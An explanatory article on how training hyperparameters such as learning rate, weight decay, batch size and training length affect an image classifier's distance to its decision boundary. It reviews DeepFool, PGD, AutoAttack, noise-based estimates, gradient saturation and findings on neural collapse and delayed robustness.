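# How training hyperparameters affect a classifier's resistance to gradually growing input perturbations

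## What does it mean for a classifier to resist a gradually growing perturbation, and how is that measured?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets these weights using labelled examples. Good networks make few mistakes on ordinary pictures, but small alterations can change their answers. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to this in 2013 using alterations too faint for a person to see. Noise, blur and fog also cause errors, though they usually alter the picture much more.

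In either case, one can start with an unaltered picture, change it gradually, and note the point at which the predicted class changes. That point can differ even between networks with the same architecture (the arrangement of layers) and training pictures, because it can depend on the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as its length and the size of each adjustment to the weights. Studies of how hyperparameters affect this point have reached conflicting conclusions, and they also measure different things.

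### Scores, boundaries and paths

An image classifier receives a picture as a list x of d numbers. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072. The classifier computes one score per class from x and predicts the class with the highest score. The score margin is the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) defines the decision boundary as the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score.

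Now pick a direction v of length 1 and move along the path x + tv, with t growing from zero. The prediction stays the same until the path crosses the boundary, and the value of t at the first crossing is the flip point for that direction. (An experimenter who tries only a few values of t can step over a thin sliver of another class without noticing it.) Another direction will generally have another flip point. The smallest one over all directions is the boundary distance:

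Δ(x) = min ‖r‖, over all changes r for which x + r receives a different class from x.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) calls this quantity the robustness of the classifier at x. A worst-case perturbation is one found by an optimisation procedure that searches for the smallest change that flips the class, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. The size ‖r‖ is usually the Euclidean length, or ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes. The main alternative is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single number in the input.

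### What the hyperparameters do

Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The standard procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeats a small update many thousands of times. Write θ for the weights and L for the loss. One update draws a batch of B training examples and computes

g = (average of the gradient of L over the batch) + λθ

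v ← μv + g

θ ← θ − ηv

where v is now a running total of past gradients, starting at zero. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss.

The learning rate η scales every step. Momentum μ controls how long old gradients keep affecting v. If every gradient were g, v would approach g/(1 − μ), or 10g at the common value μ = 0.9. Weight decay λ pulls all weights towards zero. Without momentum or a gradient from the data, each update would multiply the weights by 1 − ηλ. At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that factor is 0.99995, so the weights would shrink by about 2% over 400 updates. Weight decay is the simplest form of regularisation, the general name for methods that limit what a network can fit.

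The batch size B is the number of examples averaged to compute each gradient, so a smaller batch gives a noisier estimate of the gradient's direction. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and N examples make N/B updates per epoch. Doubling the batch size at a fixed number of epochs therefore halves the amount of training, as measured by updates.

A training recipe is a full set of such choices, together with the loss and any routine alteration of the training pictures (flips, crops, added noise). *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) and *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio, 2021), which both recur below, illustrate the range of recipes. Their pictures come from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger set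 in a thousand classes.

| Setting | Ford and colleagues, Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Ford and colleagues, Inception v3, ImageNet | Kunhardt and colleagues, ResNet50, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 1.6, after a ten-epoch rise from a lower value | 0.1 |
| Later learning rate | times 0.2 at epochs 60, 120 and 160 | times 0.975 every epoch | divided by 10 halfway through |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.00008 | 0.0005 |
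| Batch size | 128 | 4,096 | 125 |
| Epochs | 200 | 130 | 125 |
| Total updates, roughly | 78,000 | 41,000 | 50,000 |

Kunhardt and colleagues set momentum to 0.9. They chose their settings because these performed best in preliminary trials. This is common practice, but it does not show how other settings would have affected robustness.

### Boundary distance for a linear classifier

For one kind of classifier the distance has an exact formula. Take two classes and a single score f(x) = w·x + b, with the sign of f deciding the class. The boundary is the flat surface where f = 0. A change r alters the score by w·r, so reaching the boundary requires w·r = −f(x). Since |w·r| can never exceed ‖w‖ times ‖r‖, the length of r must be at least |f(x)|/‖w‖. A change that points straight along w, or straight against it, attains this minimum. Hence

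Δ(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

Let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4). The score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and the length of w is 5, so the distance from x to the decision boundary is 20/5 = 4. The shortest change that reaches the boundary is (−2.4, −3.2), which moves x to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is zero.

Doubling w and b raises the score at x to 40 and the length of w to 10, so the distance from x to the boundary is still 4. The boundary does not move, and every point keeps its class. A high score is therefore not evidence that the boundary is far away unless we also know how steeply the score changes with the input. The same holds near any input to a neural network, with the gradient of the score margin in place of w. Training can make a network more confident by scaling up its scores without moving any flip point.

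The distance depends on the norm. If each coordinate may change by at most ε, the score can fall by at most ε(3 + 4) = 7ε, so the ℓ∞ distance is 20/7, or about 2.86.

### Random directions and worst-case directions

If the perturbation follows a random direction v instead of the worst-case one, then in the linear case it reaches the boundary at t = Δ/|cos α|, where α is the angle between v and w. In d dimensions, the squared cosines of the angles between v and any d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the squared cosine with w averages 1/d, and a typical |cos α| is around 1/√d. A random perturbation therefore typically has to grow about √d times as large as the worst-case one to reach the boundary, or about 55 times as large for 3,072 inputs.

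That figure gives only a rough scale, and individual directions vary widely around it. If the boundary is flat and a crossing on either side of x counts, about a third of random lines through x meet it within 55 times the worst-case distance, and half within about 82 times. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves bounds for the general case, in which the search for the smallest change may use a random subspace of m dimensions. The distance within the subspace scales as √(d/m) times the worst-case distance Δ. The bounds are loose for m = 1, running from about 0.3√d to 33√d times Δ when the theorem's failure parameter is 0.05, but they tighten quickly as m grows. A random subspace with a hundredth of the input dimensions contains a class-flipping change about ten times the worst-case length, which may still be hard to see.

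Fawzi and colleagues proved that this also holds for networks, whose boundaries curve, as long as the boundary between each nearby pair of classes is flat enough. They measure flatness by the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side. They could not compute this curvature directly for real networks, so they compared predicted with measured distances on 1,000 samples for each of four networks, with subspaces from the full space down to a hundredth of its dimensions. The average ratio of measured to predicted distance was between 1.00 and 1.10. Two-dimensional slices through the input space also showed nearly straight boundaries, except where the boundaries of different classes met.

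*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an earlier linear example in which the worst-case distance is 0.1 regardless of dimension. At d = 2,500, the classifier withstands random noise at least 15 times larger than that distance. The factor is below √2,500 = 50 because the paper uses a stricter measure, which allows the class to change in only 1% of noise draws.

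### From errors under noise to distance

That 1% criterion points to a way of estimating the boundary distance with no search at all. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x. If the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary, only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that component is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The error rate μ is the chance that it exceeds the distance. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

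Δ(x) = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

Ford and colleagues use the error rate under Gaussian noise to estimate the distance to the nearest error. At σ = 0.1, an error rate of 1% implies a distance of 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical noise vector of that strength has length 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. A classifier that is right on 99% of noisy copies at distance 5.54 therefore has an error more than 20 times closer, and this can happen without an unusually shaped decision boundary.

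They then checked real networks by finding, for each test picture, the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified and comparing it with the distance to the nearest error that an optimisation attack could find. Most points lay close to the line that the half-space formula predicts. The largest departures came from a network that had undergone adversarial training, which uses pictures altered during training to make the current network fail. Its boundary was further away than the formula predicted from its noise errors.

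The fit is good on average but can be poor for a single image. In one ImageNet example, 0.1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle", which predicts an error at distance 0.246. An attack aimed at a chosen class found an error at 0.189, fairly close to the prediction. An attack that could end in any class found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

If a classifier's error rate under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is μ, below one half, then the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that the median distance from a noisy picture to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This holds for any error set, and a half-space gives the largest median distance, equal to the bound. Noise is therefore a useful check on attack results. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had only made attacks fail, and none of them did better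 under Gaussian noise.

### DeepFool: searching for the nearest flip

Most studies of boundary distance in networks use a search. Computing the exact distance is infeasible for all but small networks, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built DeepFool, an algorithm that applies the linear formula repeatedly. For two classes, it works as follows.

1. At the current point, compute the score f and its gradient ∇f, and replace the network by the linear function that matches both.
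2. Move by −f∇f/‖∇f‖², the shortest step to that linear function's boundary.
3. Repeat from the new point until the class changes.
4. Add up the steps and lengthen the total by 2%, because the steps often converge on the boundary without crossing it.

An example with a curved boundary shows why the total change is lengthened at the end. Let the boundary be a circle of radius 2 around the origin, with score f = x₁² + x₂² − 4, and suppose the point starts at (4, 0), which is 2 away from the boundary. The first three steps move it along the horizontal axis to 2.5, 2.05 and 2.0006, where the score is still positive because the point is outside the circle. Lengthening the total change of 1.9994 by 2% gives 2.039, which puts the point just inside the circle.

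With more than two classes, DeepFool computes the gap between the original class's score and each other class's score, divides each gap by the length of its gradient, and steps towards the class with the smallest result. The procedure is greedy and may not find the shortest change that flips the class. But any change it returns does flip the class, so the length of that change is an upper bound on the true distance.

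A loose bound can greatly overstate the distance to the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the length of each change by the length of the picture and averaged the results over the test set. For one CIFAR-10 network, the average was 0.023 with DeepFool and 0.12 with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of equal size in every coordinate. The fast gradient sign method therefore placed the boundary about five times as far away as DeepFool did. Comparisons between training recipes are valid only if the search works about equally well on each of the resulting networks. When DeepFool failed to find a change that flipped the class, Mickisch and colleagues added noise to the picture and tried again until it found one.

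### PGD and AutoAttack: fixing the size in advance

The other common approach is to fix a perturbation size ε and search for any change within that size that flips the predicted class. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under such an attack. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly with no attack.

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, popularised. It starts at the picture, or at a random point within ε of it. Each iteration computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, not the weights, and moves every coordinate by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. If the result lies more than ε from the original picture, the attack pulls it back to the edge of the permitted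 region:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α sign(∇L(xₜ)) ),

where Π is the pulling back. In the linear example above, with ε measured in the ℓ∞ norm, PGD at ε = 2 can lower the score from 20 only to 6 and fails. At ε = 3 it brings the score to −1 and succeeds.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. PGD later proved less reliable in practice. Croce and Hein (2020) traced many of its failures to its fixed step size and its loss in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. With that loss, rescaling the classifier's scores can shrink the gradients to zero and stall the attack, even though it doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions.

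Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the pictures that survived the ones before:

- a version of PGD that starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far;
- the same method with a loss that divides the score margin by another gap between scores, so that rescaling has no effect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest class-flipping change;
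- Square Attack, a query attack, which uses only the network's outputs and no gradients.

AutoAttack requires the user to set only ε and the norm. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) bases its public ranking on AutoAttack. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, it fixes ε at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for ImageNet. Even a strong attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an image that survives may have a neighbour within ε that the classifier labels differently but the attack missed.

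PGD also produces a path, but its iterations are not a gradually growing perturbation. From a random start, the change may already be large before the first iteration, and later iterations mostly move it around inside the permitted region. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the number of iterations as a separate axis. A defence that falls to zero accuracy only after 100 iterations counts as more resistant than one that falls after 10, though the worst-case accuracy of both is zero. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded such paths for 3,000 correctly classified pictures per network, using small networks and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. Two adversarially trained networks showed a similar rise in loss and similarly steady gradients, even though their robust accuracies differed substantially. The iteration at which the class first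 flipped separated them better. However, that number depends on the step size, so it can be used to compare networks only under an identical attack, and it measures how much work the attack takes more than how much the picture changes.

### Why a curve says more than one size

Given a boundary distance for every test picture, with zero for those the network already gets wrong, robust accuracy at every size follows at once:

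ρ(ε) = the share of test pictures whose distance exceeds ε.

Robust accuracy at ε = 0 is the clean accuracy, and it can only fall as ε grows. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, base their evaluation on curves of robust accuracy against ε, which they estimate by running many minimum-distance attacks and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The curves of two networks can cross, and then which network is more robust depends on ε. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from the standard value in AutoAttack rankings, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places under the ℓ2 norm, and all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two places under ℓ∞.

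A more basic difficulty for research on hyperparameters is that the standard perturbation sizes suit networks that have had adversarial training. Standard training on ordinary pictures tends to leave the boundary much closer. In the worked noise example it was 0.23 away, less than half the usual ℓ2 size of 0.5. A study that reports results only at the standard size can therefore miss a twofold effect of training. Suppose one training recipe gives distances near 0.1 for almost every picture and another gives distances near 0.2. At ε = 0.5 both networks score close to zero, so the recipes look equally bad. At ε = 0.15 the first network has failed almost completely, while the second has hardly begun to fail.

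Several ways of condensing the curve exist. The area under all of it equals the average boundary distance, again with zeros for misclassified pictures. Kunhardt and colleagues took the area between two sizes ε₀ and ε₁ and divided it by the accuracy at ε₀ and by the width of the interval:

R = (1 / (f(ε₀)(ε₁ − ε₀))) × ∫ f(ε) dε, from ε₀ to ε₁,

where f(ε) is the accuracy under attack. R is 1 if accuracy never falls and close to 0 if it collapses at once. Dividing by the starting accuracy stops a network from looking robust merely because it began higher. It also discards something. A network that falls steadily from 95% to 47.5% and another that falls steadily from 80% to 40% receive the same R, although the first classifies more pictures correctly at every size. Their measurements used nine values of ε between 0 and 0.3 and the one-step fast gradient sign method, which they judged sufficient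 for networks without defences. A stronger search would be likely to pull the curves down, and not necessarily by the same amount for each network.

The full curve also helps expose a broken attack. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes extending the horizontal axis until the attack succeeds on every picture and verifying that a larger permitted change always raises the success rate. Large enough changes should reduce any classifier to guessing. If accuracy levels off above chance, the attack has failed and the classifier may be no more robust than before.

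### Severity ladders and the spread of embeddings

Common corruptions, such as blur, fog, noise or compression, are not chosen by an adversary and have no natural unit of length, so researchers grade them by severity. Ford and colleagues used a benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severity levels. The results on the benchmark's ImageNet version are relevant to whether clean accuracy predicts robustness. Croce and colleagues summarise such tests by averaging accuracy over all kinds and levels.

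The average doesn't show the flip point, which is the level at which each picture first changes class. Two networks can have the same average even if one fails gradually on every corruption and the other fails completely on a few. The levels also aren't comparable across kinds of corruption, since level 3 fog and level 3 blur are both "moderate" only because the designers chose them to be. For studying gradual change, accuracy at each level is more useful than the average, and the flip point is more useful still, though five levels give only a coarse measure of it.

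Small details of procedure can change measured accuracy more than the differences under study do. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on two versions of images with the most severe level of Gaussian noise, which look almost the same to a person. The network was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory, but 10% accurate on the published files, which had been JPEG-compressed after the noise was added.

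*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure that doesn't use class labels. Many systems now start from a foundation model, a large pre-trained network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, for other programs to use. An editing operation can produce many versions of a picture, for instance one for each permitted level of JPEG compression. The measure, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all these versions. Every embedding has length 1, so the radius lies between 0, when the edits don't change the embedding, and 1. A larger radius means less robustness.

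They required five properties of such a measure: it ranges from 0 to 1, never decreases when the set of edits grows, equals 0 when all embeddings coincide, equals 1 when they balance out around the origin, and doesn't change when the whole embedding space rotates. Measures based on the two most distant embeddings fail the fourth requirement. For example, three embeddings spaced evenly around a circle balance out, but the widest angle between any two is 120 degrees, so the cosine-based measure gives 0.75. The radius of the smallest enclosing ball gives the required 1. For an operation with a continuous range of strengths, five evenly spaced strengths were enough for a stable estimate, while random sampling needed 20 or more.

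Under JPEG compression, the average radius on ImageNet images was 0.038 for a version of Meta's DINO v2 and 0.084 for a version of OpenAI's CLIP with the same architecture and size. Under defocus blur, DINO v2 had the larger average radius, at 0.146 compared with 0.108 for CLIP. Classifiers that used the embeddings tended to be less accurate when the radii were larger, and the relation was close enough to linear for Liu and colleagues to predict one from the other.

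The radius cannot shrink as stronger edits join the set, so plotting it against the maximum strength gives a curve of gradual change without any labels. The curve does not show where the prediction flips, because DivergenceRadius measures only how far the embedding moves, and a flip also depends on the embedding's distance from the boundary of whatever classifier uses it. An embedding can move far within one class's region without changing the prediction, or cross a nearby boundary after a very small move.

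## Does longer training move the decision boundary towards the data or away from it?

In some experiments, the distance from the data to the decision boundary shrinks as standard training goes on, while in others it grows, sometimes long after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training images. The experiments cover different stretches of training, use different networks and search for the boundary in different ways. The search method matters more than usual here because long training can make networks extremely confident, which can stall some attacks even if the boundary hasn't moved.

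### Shrinking distances over the first 40 epochs

Mickisch and colleagues trained a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST for 40 epochs with cross-entropy loss. In every epoch, they estimated the distance from the data to the decision boundary by running DeepFool on 1,000 randomly picked pictures, once for the ℓ2 norm and once for the ℓ∞ norm.

Before the first update, the images were very close to the decision boundary. Their average distance from it jumped after one epoch, then fell, steeply at first and more slowly later. Training and test error fell over the same epochs, so the updates that made the network more accurate also brought the boundary closer to the images. Training and test images were about the same distance from the boundary.

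Mickisch and colleagues considered two explanations for the decline and found evidence against both. Overfitting should have raised the test error, but the error kept falling. The networks might also have lacked the capacity to combine accuracy with a distant boundary, but the same architectures behaved differently under adversarial training, which replaced half of each batch with images altered by PGD. On Fashion-MNIST, the average distance again jumped after the first epoch, but then stayed fairly high, with a slight decline that began later. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the ℓ2 distance was nearly twice as large as under standard training, and the ℓ∞ distance rose steadily. The MNIST runs are better evidence against the capacity explanation because both kinds of training reached near-zero error there. Longer adversarial training on harder data can cause a different problem, called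 robust overfitting.

Part of the decline in correctly classified pictures' average distance from the boundary comes from pictures that were previously misclassified. Misclassified pictures lie closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and training pushes the boundary towards them. Once the boundary passes such a picture, the picture counts as correct but is still very close to the boundary, which lowers the average. Mickisch and colleagues judged that this could not explain the whole trend, since the distances of correctly classified pictures shifted towards zero more generally.

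The average distance of correctly classified pictures to the boundary also differs from the area under the curve of robust accuracy, which counts misclassified pictures as zero. Suppose accuracy rises from 80% to 90% while the average distance of the correct pictures falls from 1.0 to 0.9. The area under the curve then goes from 0.80 to 0.81. The average distance can therefore shrink while the network resists perturbation about as well as before, if misclassified pictures count as zero.

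The evidence is narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract lists CIFAR-10 alongside the two greyscale datasets, but the posted version defers the CIFAR-10 results and the discussion of the architectures to a later version. The Fashion-MNIST network had also not reached competitive error rates by epoch 40. Mickisch and colleagues state that the distance to the decision boundary keeps declining with longer training, and their MNIST network does show a small further decline after quickly reaching almost zero error.

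### Rising distances after the zero-error point

The zero-error point is the moment in training when a network first classifies every training example correctly. Practitioners usually train well past it. The cross-entropy loss is still above zero at the zero-error point, and the network can lower it by making more confident predictions. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied this late phase in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* and found that the decision boundary moved away from the data.

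The experiments combined three architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) with seven datasets, including MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Training lasted 350 epochs (300 for ImageNet), with momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005 (0.0001 for ImageNet) and two tenfold cuts in the learning rate. Each combination was trained at 10 or 25 learning rates, 480 networks in all, and the network with the lowest final test error was kept. Because some datasets contain wrong labels, training error was treated as zero at 99.9% training accuracy (99.6% for ImageNet).

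For each of the 21 combinations, they ran DeepFool on 100 test pictures, divided the length of each change by the length of the picture, and averaged the results. Between the zero-error point and the last epoch, this measure rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452. Clean accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points.

The mean gain is almost ten times the median, so the gains must have been very uneven. The 21 gains add up to about 5.15. The lower 11 are each at most 0.0252, so they contribute at most 0.28, and the other ten must average at least 0.49, which is nearly half the norm of a picture. For comparison, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured a whole distance to the boundary of 0.023 for a CIFAR-10 network on the same kind of scale. Preprocessing may account for some of this difference, because Papyan and colleagues subtracted the mean from every pixel, which reduces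 the pictures' norm and raises the ratio if they computed it afterwards. DeepFool may also have returned oversized changes for some networks, so the median is the safer figure.

Papyan and colleagues connected the gains to a pattern they named neural collapse. The last layer of a network receives a list of numbers, called features, for each picture. Late in training, the features of all training pictures in a class move closer to their class average. The class averages, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread as far apart as possible, so that the cosine between any two approaches −1/(C − 1) for C classes. With ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees. The last layer's weights line up with these averages, and the network comes to assign each picture to the class whose average is nearest to its features.

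When clusters in feature space are tight and widely spaced, the features must move a long way before the predicted class changes. But robustness depends on how much the image must change, so this spacing gives little protection if tiny changes to the pixels produce large changes in the features.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested whether neural collapse makes a classifier robust. They trained a VGG and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, well past the point of zero training error, and confirmed that each class's features had collapsed into a tight cluster. A ten-step PGD attack at 8/255 then reduced accuracy to 0%, moving the images' features to within a small angle of a wrong class's average. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly disturbed the clusters. They also trained robust networks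 with TRADES, a method that balances clean and robust accuracy, and these did not collapse. Neural collapse is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness.

A change of 8/255 in each of 3,072 coordinates has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so total failure at that size shows that every picture had an error within a distance of 1.74. Distances to the decision boundary could have doubled or halved below that limit without affecting this result, so it does not refute the gains that Papyan and colleagues measured.

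### Delayed robustness

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) report a much larger late gain in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*. "Grokking" usually means a rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. They looked for a similar delay in accuracy under attack. They trained a narrow ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, a common component discussed below, and attacked it with PGD throughout training. The network began to resist the attack after about 10,000 updates. By 200,000 updates, its robust accuracy almost matched its clean accuracy.

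The paper reports the same delay, which it calls delayed robustness, in other convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in a ResNet-18 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and in a small language model attacked through its internal word representations. A fully connected network trained on only 1,000 MNIST digits in batches of 200 began to resist perturbations at around 10,000 updates, or about 2,000 passes through its training set.

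Their explanation starts from the shape of the function a network computes. Most of these networks use rectified linear units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit puts a bend into the function, and between bends the scores are linear in the input. To estimate how many bends lie near a picture, Humayun and colleagues stepped a short distance both ways along 25 random perpendicular directions. They then counted, in each layer, the units whose input was positive at some of these points and negative at others.

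The count usually fell at first, rose while the network was fitting its training data, and then fell again. During the second fall, which always came before the rise in robustness, the bends moved away from the pictures and gathered around the decision boundary. In one MNIST network, two squares near the boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 linear pieces, while two squares of the same size further away contained 33,273 and 32,018.

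The migration of the bends is a real change in geometry, and the count of bends uses neither the labels nor the loss. But the count doesn't measure how far the data is from the boundary. A purely linear classifier has no bends and can still have a boundary right next to its data. For the migration to make the classifier robust, the score must also fall slowly enough across the large linear piece around each picture. Humayun and colleagues found the steepest slopes near the boundary, which is consistent with this, but they did not compute distances.

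Batch normalisation removed the effect. This component takes the value that each unit receives, subtracts the average over the current batch, and divides by the standard deviation. Ignoring a trainable offset that follows, a unit with weights w then bends where w·z = m, with z the layer's input and m the average of w·z over the batch. The squared distance from an input to that bend is

(w·z − m)² / ‖w‖²,

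and the average of this quantity over the batch is smallest when m is exactly the value that batch normalisation subtracts. The component thus places bends among the data, the opposite of the migration. When Humayun and colleagues added it to a convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, delayed robustness either disappeared or came much later. They also note that high-performing networks almost all use it, which limits how far the finding applies to ordinary practice.

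Other settings changed when the gains appeared. Raising the batch size from 64 to 512 made them appear earlier in a ResNet-18. Each update then covers eight times as many pictures, so extra passes through the data may explain some of this. More layers, wider layers and more training examples also made the gains appear earlier, while fitting randomly labelled digits delayed them. The paper's summary table lists heavier weight decay as a cause of delay, but its text describes an effect that can go in either direction.

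### How confidence can imitate robustness

The earlier linear classifier, with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and a score of 20 at x, can show how confidence stalls PGD. Let the score be the margin between two classes, with individual scores of 10 and −10. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the wrong class a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + e²⁰) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss has size p‖w‖, which is tiny, but PGD still works because it uses only the sign of each coordinate.

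Multiplying w and b by five leaves the boundary where it is, but changes the class scores at x to 50 and −50. The margin becomes 100, and p drops to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Computers usually hold these values as 32-bit numbers, whose smallest positive normal value is about 10⁻³⁸, so the computed gradient can be exactly zero. If it is, its sign is also zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point and the picture counts as robust at every ε.

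These are saturated gradients. With 32-bit numbers, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 at a margin of about 17, and the corresponding part of the gradient becomes zero. The rest of the gradient becomes unreliable at a margin of about 87 and is certain to become zero not far above 103.

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found this in networks given only standard training. The networks had to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. A ResNet-20 gave one filled example scores of 49.2 and −48.6, almost the same as in the scaled-up classifier above, and the example's gradient was zero. A similar example with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient.

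The effect on measured robustness was large. Mahmood and colleagues attacked a ResNet-20 with AutoAttack's version of PGD, using two different losses. With cross-entropy, the network's accuracy was 16.8% at ε = 4/255, 30.4% at 8/255 and 64.7% at 16/255. This rise shows that the attack was failing. With a loss based on the gap between the raw scores, which avoids the softmax, accuracy was 0% at all three sizes. Another ResNet-20, trained without ambiguous marks, kept 100% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack even when every pixel could take any value. For a linear classifier and one of two transformer networks, however, the two losses gave almost the same results.

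DeepFool can go wrong too, in a way that depends on what it receives. For two classes with score margin m and slope G, the distance in a linear classifier is m/G, and DeepFool finds it in one step if it works with raw scores. If it works with probabilities, it divides the gap between the two probabilities by the slope of that gap. The gap is tanh(m/2), and its slope is G/(2cosh²(m/2)), so the step has length

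2 sinh(m/2) cosh(m/2) / G = sinh(m) / G.

This step is too long whenever m is above zero. It exceeds the true distance by 18% at m = 1, and is about 15 times the true distance at m = 5 and about 1,100 times at m = 10. The step crosses the boundary, the class changes, and DeepFool stops and reports the step's length. A network that only scaled up its scores during training would therefore appear to gain robustness very quickly.

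### How much of the late gain could be an artefact?

Saturation is not a plausible cause of the decline in distance that Mickisch and colleagues measured. They describe DeepFool as acting on the softmax outputs. If their code did that, rising confidence would have inflated the later distances, and the true decline would be steeper than the reported one. They recommend checking the distances with other strong attacks or with formal verification.

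The gains that Papyan and colleagues report late in training are harder to judge, because their main text does not specify whether DeepFool used scores or probabilities. The softmax would not affect the results if it used scores, but if it used probabilities, a few very confident networks could produce the gap they report between mean and median. All of their runs used weight decay, which limited the growth of the weights and so made extreme margins less likely, though still possible.

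Humayun and colleagues' main experiment is the most vulnerable to saturation. It used PGD on a network trained without weight decay by Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, so nothing explicitly limited the size of the scores. If saturation occurred, every picture that the network classifies with enough confidence would survive the attack at any ε, and robust accuracy would climb until it met clean accuracy. They report something close to this, although the results would look the same if the boundary had really moved beyond the attack's reach.

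Su and colleagues trained their networks on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs in batches of 128. This comes to about 156,000 updates, not far short of 200,000, yet a similar ten-step PGD attack still defeated the networks completely. Long training therefore doesn't always saturate the gradients or produce robustness. These networks used batch normalisation, so their failure agrees with Humayun and colleagues' own account.

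Two further observations suggest that the gains are not purely an artefact. Adding batch normalisation removes them, which saturation does not obviously explain, because batch normalisation puts no limit on the final scores. More importantly, Humayun and colleagues repeated one test with AutoAttack and found that resistance to it also increased during the delayed rise in test accuracy. Saturation alone should not defeat AutoAttack, because its Square Attack component needs no gradients. However, they report no numbers for this test in their text. The test also concerns delayed generalisation, where clean accuracy is rising too, so some increase in robust accuracy is expected, since an image must be classified correctly to count as robust.

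In *GrokAlign*, a later paper from the same research group, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network on 1,024 CIFAR-10 pictures for 36,000 updates in batches of 256, or 9,000 epochs. With weight decay as the only regularisation, accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 fell as training progressed. The loss was the squared error between the scores and their targets. It involves no softmax, and raising the scores without limit does not reduce it.

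Walker and colleagues explain such declines through the Jacobian, the table of slopes of each score with respect to each input number. They call a network aligned at a picture x if every row of the Jacobian is a multiple of x. In a two-class linear classifier with no offset and x = (3, 4), the weights (5, 0) give a boundary distance of 3, while the aligned weights (3, 4) give 5, which is the length of x and the largest distance possible. They prove a corresponding result for any network whose local Jacobian has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one vector. The proof covers only the linear piece that contains the picture, so a neighbouring piece could still contain a closer boundary.

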